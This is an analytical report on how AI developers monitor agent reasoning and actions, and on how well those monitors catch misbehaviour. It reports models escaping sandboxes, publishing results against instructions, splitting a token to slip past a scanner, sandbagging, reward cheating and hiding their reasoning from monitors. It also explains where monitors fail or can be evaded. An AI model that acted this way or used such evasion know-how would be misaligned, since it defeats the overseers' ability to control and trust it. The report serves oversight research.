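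OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It would be useful for that documentation to include a log of everything each grader could read, because an outside reviewer could then check the company's commitment without needing the reasoning.

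### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

The model that split the authentication token was an OpenAI research model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it also got around a sandbox to publish its results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, although OpenAI had told it to post them only to the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions.

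The monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction set by the user or by OpenAI. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm is false. This means that someone who knows the task reviews the alert, and OpenAI doesn't need a specialist for each one. But a user who wants the task finished may approve too quickly.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out before it ran. Severity ratings based on what happened can therefore make a monitor look better than ratings based on what the agent tried to do. The reruns also didn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour,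 which makes it hard to compare catch rates before and after the change.

OpenAI doesn't say whether this monitor reads the thinking tokens. In the authentication-token case, it might not have needed to, because the model described its plan to get around the scanner both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A monitor that read only the sequence of commands would have had to infer the purpose of the two fragments.

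### OpenAI's layered monitor

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a restricted environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the agents first reached the internet through an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI used to fetch code packages, and eventually accessed test solutions in Hugging Face's database. OpenAI then greatly expanded its monitoring.

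OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a staged system that ends with human responders. The first stage uses activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for warning signs and don't read its text. The probes use little compute, and OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag.

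That sample is much better at catching repeated problems than single incidents. If the probes miss one bad transcript, it has a 5% chance of reaching the next stage. If they miss 20 similar ones, the chance that at least one reaches it is 64%. The sample also helps OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss.

At the next stage, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate an evaluation. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent examines the evidence. This agent can read transcripts from earlier in the job, check what an evaluation was meant to test and run code. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents and for questions about the model's alignment. A security investigator might need to stop an agent at once, while an alignment investigator can take longer to work out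 why it misbehaved.

OpenAI sends the work of its frontier training runs and internal coding agents straight to the language-model reviewer, without using probes first. The reviewer reads the work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Because a single turn can last much longer than 30 minutes, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least that often. Agents can keep acting between checks. Their work gets a more careful first reading than other traffic, but if the reviewer accepts a convincing excuse in the text, OpenAI has no separate signal from the model's internal activity.

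To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems in the original incident. The September breach is better evidence, because the system caught it during the training run, whereas OpenAI had studied the Hugging Face incident before designing the system. Neither case shows how much the thinking tokens contributed, since the reviewer could also see the agents' commands. OpenAI could find out by replaying both with the reasoning removed.

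The Tribune reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal use of its coding agent, Codex. By November, coverage had expanded to all internal deployments that use tools and most external settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood, who examined the system as of 21 July, found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

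OpenAI's design reads the thinking tokens, so it can catch an agent that states a bad intention before its commands reveal one. It puts the most effort into the most suspicious cases. In return, OpenAI has to store and protect a large amount of reasoning, accept some delay, and keep the monitor's verdicts out of the rewards for the training runs that the monitor covers.

### Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code

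The two-stage classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning or messages. Its fast first stage keeps cost and delay down.

Withholding the agent's explanations also stops the agent from talking the classifier into approving something. In the earlier example of the deleted audit log, the classifier could look for permission only in the user's messages. It works equally well when the thinking tokens are missing or misleading, and it gives developers no reason to make the reasoning look respectable.

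Because the classifier reads only commands, it can't use an agent's honest reasoning as evidence. The agent that split the authentication token stated in its reasoning what it was doing, but the classifier would have to recognise the trick from the code. It may also block a strange-looking command because it can't see the agent's good reason for running it. And it can't detect when an agent works out the right answer in its thinking tokens and then submits a different one.

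Anthropic's choice suits a product whose classifier must act quickly on each command, while OpenAI's choice suits investigations, where a reviewer can take longer and needs to know what the agent was trying to do. An operator with access to the reasoning could use one monitor to block dangerous commands without reading the agent's explanation, and a second to read the thinking tokens afterwards.

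### OwlSight, a small monitor for reasoning alone

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, trained a monitor that reads the thinking tokens and the task context, but not the final answer or the results of tool calls. In the pricing example, leaving out the answer would save only 5% of the tokens in a full reading. OwlSight saves money mainly because it is small. Its main version has 4 billion parameters and gives a score without writing out any reasoning of its own. It could also give a verdict before the monitored model had finished its answer.

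An operator tells OwlSight in ordinary language what to look for, which can be specific, such as a leak of a particular email address, or general, such as any leak of private information. OwlSight splits long reasoning into overlapping windows, scores each one and averages the two highest scores. This makes it less likely to miss a short admission in a very long trace, but if only one window looks suspicious, the final score is about half that window's score.

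Yan and colleagues tested OwlSight on 11 kinds of behaviour. They scored each monitor as Guan and colleagues did, by multiplying its catch rate by the share of innocent transcripts it doesn't flag. OwlSight averaged 69.6 out of 100 with specific instructions and 66.8 with general ones. The best general-purpose model they tested, Qwen3.8-Flash, scored 68.3 and 55.1. The small monitor's advantage is therefore largest when the operator can't say exactly what to look for.

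| Behaviour | OwlSight, specific instruction | OwlSight, general instruction | Best other monitor, specific / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 96.8 | 87.5 | 95.6 / 94.8 |
| Leaking private information | 75.4 | 64.5 | 72.0 / 33.4 |
| Deception | 48.7 | 46.1 | 64.7 / 64.8 |
| Cheating to earn reward | 18.0 | 40.9 | 43.9 / 57.6 |

A coin flip would score 25 on this measure, so OwlSight did worse than chance at detecting reward cheating with specific instructions. Part of the problem may be that each monitor had to use one threshold for every behaviour. An operator who mainly wants to catch coding agents that cheat would do better with another monitor, or at least with a threshold chosen for that task.

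When the final output wasn't enough to tell whether a behaviour had occurred, Yan and colleagues based the label on the reasoning. For those behaviours, OwlSight's score measures how well it agrees with another reader of the same text. If the reasoning hides the model's real motive, both readers can make the same mistake, so a high score doesn't always mean that OwlSight detected what the model did.

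OwlSight also did fairly well when Yan and colleagues altered the reasoning. With specific instructions, its average fell from 69.6 to 65.5 after they compressed the text, and to 63.5 after they weakened the clues about the behaviour. With general instructions, weakening the clues lowered it from 66.8 to 56.4. These edits preserved the meaning of the reasoning, so they test the monitor less severely than a model that has learned not to mention its plan would.

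A reasoning-only monitor like OwlSight could be a cheap first check for a company that already has the thinking tokens. It shouldn't be the only monitor, because it can't detect whether an agent carried out its plan, and an agent that writes nothing suspicious in its reasoning can do anything in its tool calls without raising an alarm.

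## What to do when the reasoning reveals less

Every design that reads the thinking tokens becomes less useful if models write less in them or leave out the incriminating parts. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there (*Safety overview*, 2026). An operator can respond by relying more on the visible output or by reading the model's internal activity, and a developer can train the model to write more revealing reasoning.

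### GPT-6 Astra when nobody asks it to hide anything

OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), using Sol as the monitor for both. On average, the reasoning-only monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The hybrid monitor also scored lower on Astra, but the output-only monitor scored higher.

Length explains most of the decline. At the same effort setting, Astra writes shorter reasoning than Sol and more often writes almost none. In three tests, covering sabotage, impossible coding tasks and health questions with missing evidence, the gap between the models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. The gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where a patient's opinion shifts the model's answer, and in both, Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an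 independent rationale. Wording also mattered. In equally short traces from the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint.

The output-only monitor's improvement is only partly good news. In two tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged what had influenced them more often than Sol's did. But in a sabotage test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI attributes two other gains to monitor errors on Sol's transcripts. This explanation is puzzling because it refers to Sol's chains of thought, which an output-only monitor doesn't receive.

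### Tests of deliberate evasion

OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave, and in some tests to avoid detection, to find out what the monitors would miss.

| What Astra had to do | Monitor reading only the thinking tokens | Monitor reading everything |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy server, knowing about the monitor | Missed some attacks | Caught every attack |
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's services and hide it | Missed far more than with Sol | A specialised monitor missed almost nothing |
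| Deliberately fail knowledge questions and hide it | Caught under 11%, against nearly 100% for Sol | The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost nothing for either model |
| Solve a hard maths problem in secret during a coding task | Never fully evaded | Caught every case |

The decoy-server test comes closest to showing what Astra might do unprompted, although OpenAI had to instruct it to attack because it rarely did so by itself. When nobody mentioned a monitor, the reasoning-only monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't ask it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote far fewer thinking tokens. Some successful attacks had none, even at the highest effort settings.

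In the knowledge-question test, the production monitor failed for a different reason than the reasoning-only monitor. It caught almost no sandbagging by Sol either, although a monitor looking for sandbagging could detect it from Sol's thinking tokens. The production monitor apparently wasn't looking for it, so a better prompt might fix much of the problem for Sol. That may not help with Astra, because the monitor that missed Astra's sandbagging already had a prompt written for the purpose. On a software benchmark, that specialised monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging when OpenAI told the model to avoid detection.

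The maths test suggests a limit to Astra's evasion. Each problem normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens, and it couldn't solve one without the monitor noticing. This supports the argument that a model must write something down to carry out a long, difficult plan. But OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a monitor with a general instruction might have done worse.

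Astra can also distort measurements of how monitorable it is. When OpenAI asked it to be less monitorable on impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught less of its cheating. Asking it to be more monitorable did not help the monitor catch more. If a model became guarded only outside tests, its test scores would therefore overstate how monitorable it is in use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before release, could generally follow its raw reasoning but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. Ordinary customers would receive summaries of the reasoning, but up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

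### What OpenAI relies on besides the reasoning

OpenAI calls Astra's alignment the main protection against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. It monitors all external use of Astra with tools, using a monitor based on its internal one. OpenAI has also isolated Astra's workloads more tightly, encrypted the model's saved versions and made the model pass alignment tests before internal use.

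To compare how often the two models misbehave, OpenAI simulated both on 54,218 tasks from its own coding traffic. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. However, the company says it judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less. If the monitor was less than half as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, Astra could have misbehaved just as often.

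Evidence based on actions avoids this problem. In one test, agents could find a message board containing unauthorised instructions. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra never did. However, in AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they said it was. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to produce such attacks, Astra considered the permitted scope in its thinking tokens every time, so its reasoning still contains plenty for a monitor to read.

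OpenAI says that similar declines in future models would soon leave it with much less confidence in its current monitoring. It promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that models are aligned. OpenAI doesn't state the limit in the system card.

### More capability without written steps

Astra may write shorter reasoning because it needs less. AISI found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra solves half of the maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure is 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

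OpenAI similarly found that Astra could complete a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. This fits the monitoring tests, where most of the gap between Astra and Sol disappeared once Astra wrote as much as Sol. The finding doesn't explain the patient-opinion test, in which longer reasoning still left out what had shifted the answer.

### Architectures that repeat layers

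Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs its layers more than once before writing each token. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, for example, has 48 layers and normally runs all of them four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. More computation between tokens could reduce the need to write intermediate steps.

Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the number of loops in Ouro models. They gave the model the correct answer as a user's guess and told it not to reveal that the guess had influenced it. When they raised the number of loops from four to eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter version, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Reasoning monitorability stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks.

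Changes in the models' success rates don't seem to explain the declines, since they barely correlated with changes in monitorability (−0.126) across 32 combinations of model, task and instruction. In some examples, the deeper model treated the user's guess as a check on its own work or didn't mention it. The evidence is still thin because the logic task has only 50 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those where the guess helped at every depth, and eight loops is twice the model's default.

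Comparing looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth produced no evidence that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. The models also differed in their training, so this comparison is noisier than the experiment with Ouro. Extra loops can apparently make reasoning less revealing in particular cases, but a looped design doesn't by itself make a model hard to monitor.

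OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but that statement doesn't cover why the reasoning is shorter. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried more about the precedent than about Astra's own reasoning, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

### Control over the reasoning

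OpenAI's earlier study had been reassuring, since it found that frontier models rarely followed instructions about how to write their reasoning. It also found that they followed them less often when they reasoned for longer. In one open model, the rate fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

Astra didn't fit this pattern. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Its control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and it notes that control rose along with the model's ability to work without written steps.

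Some of the earlier reassurance from models' low compliance scores may have been misplaced. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B begin their reasoning with the same word more than 98% of the time, even when an instruction calls for something else. Simple changes to how the reasoning began, combined with an example, raised average compliance from 8% to 49% for Qwen and from 3% to 37% for OLMo. Both models could control their reasoning better than their original scores suggested, but their habitual opening prevented them from doing so.

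A model's control over its reasoning text doesn't always threaten monitoring. Across 12 models, those that were good at adding text also tended to be good at changing its style, but not at leaving things out. The average correlation was 0.61 among the adding and styling tasks and −0.29 between them and the omission tasks. Van Deventer and colleagues found that skill at adding and styling mostly went with higher monitorability, while skill at omission often went with lower. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, but the distinction makes sense because writing in capitals on request doesn't hide anything. Developers should therefore report control over omission separately. Astra's control rose for all eight types of instruction, including instructions to avoid certain words.

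### Tracking the decline with g-mean²

Developers need a measure that they can repeat for each new model. OpenAI uses the score from Guan and colleagues' tests, which is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the catch rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Their product is called g-mean² because it is the square of their geometric mean. A monitor that catches 60% of bad transcripts and never raises a false alarm scores 0.60, and so does one that catches 75% and wrongly flags 20% of innocent transcripts. With 9,900 innocent transcripts, the second monitor would raise 1,980 false alarms. A developer should therefore publish the catch rate and the false-alarm rate beside g-mean². *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports all three at successive points in training, along with how often the model cheats, which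 can show when monitorability starts to fall.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how the method works for an open-weight model. For tests that plant an influence in the prompt, Reflection sampled 30 responses with the influence and 30 without it. It used 18 from each group to decide whether the influence had a reliable effect and kept the other 12 from each for scoring. For example, a question passes this filter if 10 of the 18 responses with a hint choose the hinted answer and only 4 of the 18 without it do. If 5 of the responses without the hint choose that answer, Reflection drops the question because chance could plausibly explain the difference.

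Scoring on separate responses matters because the filter tends to select questions where chance exaggerated the effect. If Reflection reused the same responses, it would overestimate how much influence there was to detect, and the monitor would look worse than it is.

Reflection compared Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, a similarly sized model that also exposes its full reasoning, at similar output lengths.

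| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Identifying the steps of a solution | About equal |
| Using an encoded answer planted in the prompt | About equal |
| Using a planted answer as a shortcut on science questions | Beam higher, with wide margins of error |
| Deferring to an authority's answer | Beam about 0.90, GLM 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Changing an ethical judgement to agree with the user | Both low |
| Sandbagging | Beam high, no score for GLM |

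GLM has no sandbagging score because it rarely sandbagged when Reflection tried to make it. A missing score like this one is not evidence about whether a monitor would catch the behaviour.

Reflection concludes that Beam shows "no material erosion" of monitorability. Its comparison with one competitor supports only the narrower claim that Beam is about as monitorable or more so. Erosion is a change over time, and measuring it would require comparing Beam with an earlier model or with earlier points in its own training. The evaluation also left out the group of tests in which agents sabotage code or cheat on tasks.

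Matching output lengths shows whether equally long texts are equally revealing, but Astra's main problem is that it writes less at a given effort setting. A developer should compare models at equal lengths to find out why detection declined, and at the settings customers use to find out by how much.

### Relying more on the output

When a new model's reasoning reveals less, an operator who averages the reasoning and output monitors' scores can give the output score more weight, but the threshold needs to change too. In the earlier worked example, the reasoning monitor caught 80 of 100 bad transcripts, the output monitor caught 50, and a weighted average of their scores caught 95 with 99 false alarms.

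Suppose that on a new model, the reasoning monitor catches only 20 at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the output monitor does as well as before. Suppose also that there is less text to arouse suspicion, so every reasoning score falls by one standard deviation, for good and bad transcripts alike. With the same bell curves and independent errors, the results are:

| System on the new model | Bad transcripts caught | False alarms |
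|---|---|---|
| Old weight and old threshold | 29 | 9 |
| Old weight, new threshold | 60 | 99 |
| New weight and new threshold | 67 | 99 |

Resetting the threshold helps much more than changing the weight on the reasoning from 0.58 to 0.39. It's also easier, because the operator needs only innocent transcripts from the new model, while choosing a weight also requires bad ones. The drop to nine false alarms could easily be mistaken for an improvement, so an operator should treat a sudden fall in alarms after an upgrade as a reason to recalibrate.

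Neither change restores the original 95 catches. Getting back to 95 would require the output monitor to catch about 91 bad transcripts by itself, up from 50. An operator could give it more time, more context or a stronger model. Reaching 91 may be realistic for destructive actions, since OpenAI expects many severe actions to be incriminating even without the reasoning. It's much less realistic for sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one.

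The output can also become less revealing. On three tasks where the prompt included a condition that should affect the answer, Wang and colleagues found that extra loops significantly reduced the monitorability of the actions but left that of the reasoning almost unchanged. An operator should therefore measure the monitorability of both the reasoning and the output on the new model before deciding which to rely on more.

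### Reading the model's internal activity

If a model writes nothing about an influence, as in 11.8% of Young's cases, someone reading its text may miss that influence. An activation probe, like those in the first stage of OpenAI's layered monitor, might detect it. However, a probe needs access to the model's activations as it runs, which customers of closed models don't have.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from part of their reasoning. The researchers trained a probe on each model's internal activity, forced the model to answer early, and asked Gemini-2.5-Flash whether the text so far had reached an answer.

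On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify the answer. In one example, the probe was over 90% confident before DeepSeek-R1 began to reason. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, without changing its internal preference. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates, which suggests that the models were using the written steps.

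They also compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its written reasoning lagged behind its internal state even on the harder questions. The probe tended to detect answers earlier in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 than in the smallest, which fits the idea that more capable models have less need for written steps.

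For monitoring, this is mainly evidence about timing. The monitor could eventually read the answer, so detecting it sooner with a probe matters most to an operator who wants to stop a model early. Settling on an answer early also isn't misbehaviour. The probes chose among four options, and nobody knows how well the approach would work for an open-ended plan. Even with four options, simple linear probes performed near chance, and the probes that worked combined information from many points in the text.

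*Catching rationalization in the act* tests a task closer to what a monitor has to do. It uses probes to detect whether a hint changed the answers of three small open models, looking only at responses that didn't mention the hint. Probes applied after the reasoning was complete outperformed a GPT-5-nano monitor that could read all of it, and probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as that monitor. In a harder version, where the probes also had to recognise when the model would resist the hint, their AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

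GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger monitor might narrow the gap. The probes were also trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of hint they were later tested on, and an operator won't have such examples for an influence nobody has anticipated.

In two of the three models, a probe could identify the hinted option more than 86% of the time at the end of the reasoning, even when the model had not followed the hint. A probe can therefore detect that the model has registered a hint, but not whether the hint affected its answer. An operator could use the probe as an extra alarm under the one-sided rule, so that a clean reading never cancels suspicion raised by the text.

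OpenAI also mentions confessions, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. Early results are poor. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models tools for reporting themselves to AI and human monitors. The models reported only about 16% of the cases that warranted it, and none of the serious ones. When instructed more strongly to use the tools, they called them more often but still didn't report any serious misbehaviour.

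### Training a model to be monitorable

Developers could instead reward reasoning that helps a monitor. Anwar and colleagues propose two ways to do this in their information-theory paper. One rewards the model when a monitor that reads its reasoning reaches the right verdict. This requires labels showing which outputs are bad. The other needs no labels and rewards reasoning that carries information about the output.

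It matters whether the developer rewards an accurate verdict or punishes a bad one. In the earlier example, a penalty for mentioning special-casing favoured silent cheating over honest code, which passed the tests only 40% of the time. Suppose the developer can also give a point whenever the monitor's verdict is right, and the monitor flags cheating only if the model mentions it. The table gives average points, including one point for passing the tests.

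| Attempt | Penalty for a flag | Reward for a right verdict | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Used alone, the reward for a correct verdict favours cheating openly, which keeps the monitor useful but doesn't improve the code. With both, honest work earns the most. However, the developer must know which attempts involved cheating to tell whether the verdict was correct. This approach therefore makes sense where reliable labels exist during training but not in deployment, and it depends on the model staying open about cheating once deployed.

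The label-free method measures how much more predictable the output becomes given the reasoning. If an edit had a 10% chance given only the prompt and an 80% chance given the thinking tokens as well, the reasoning made it eight times as likely and scores three bits. Reasoning that only repeats the request scores zero. Anwar and colleagues found that both methods substantially improved monitor accuracy in several environments, and that they kept the reasoning from deteriorating when training rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor.

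The label-free reward doesn't target misbehaviour directly, since reasoning can predict much of an output without revealing what is wrong with it. It would discourage occasional mismatches between plan and output, like those Anwar and colleagues collected in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, because they make the output harder to predict. But if a model consistently did the opposite of its plan, its output would still be predictable, so the reward wouldn't discourage it.

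Any such reward also puts direct pressure on the thinking tokens, and OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure to its frontier models. Even if the reward is meant to encourage openness, a model could learn to write whatever a flawed monitor scores highly. OpenAI says it's investigating ways to encourage monitorability without giving models an incentive to obscure their reasoning. A developer who uses such a reward should test the trained model with monitors that weren't used in training, on kinds of misbehaviour that the training didn't cover.
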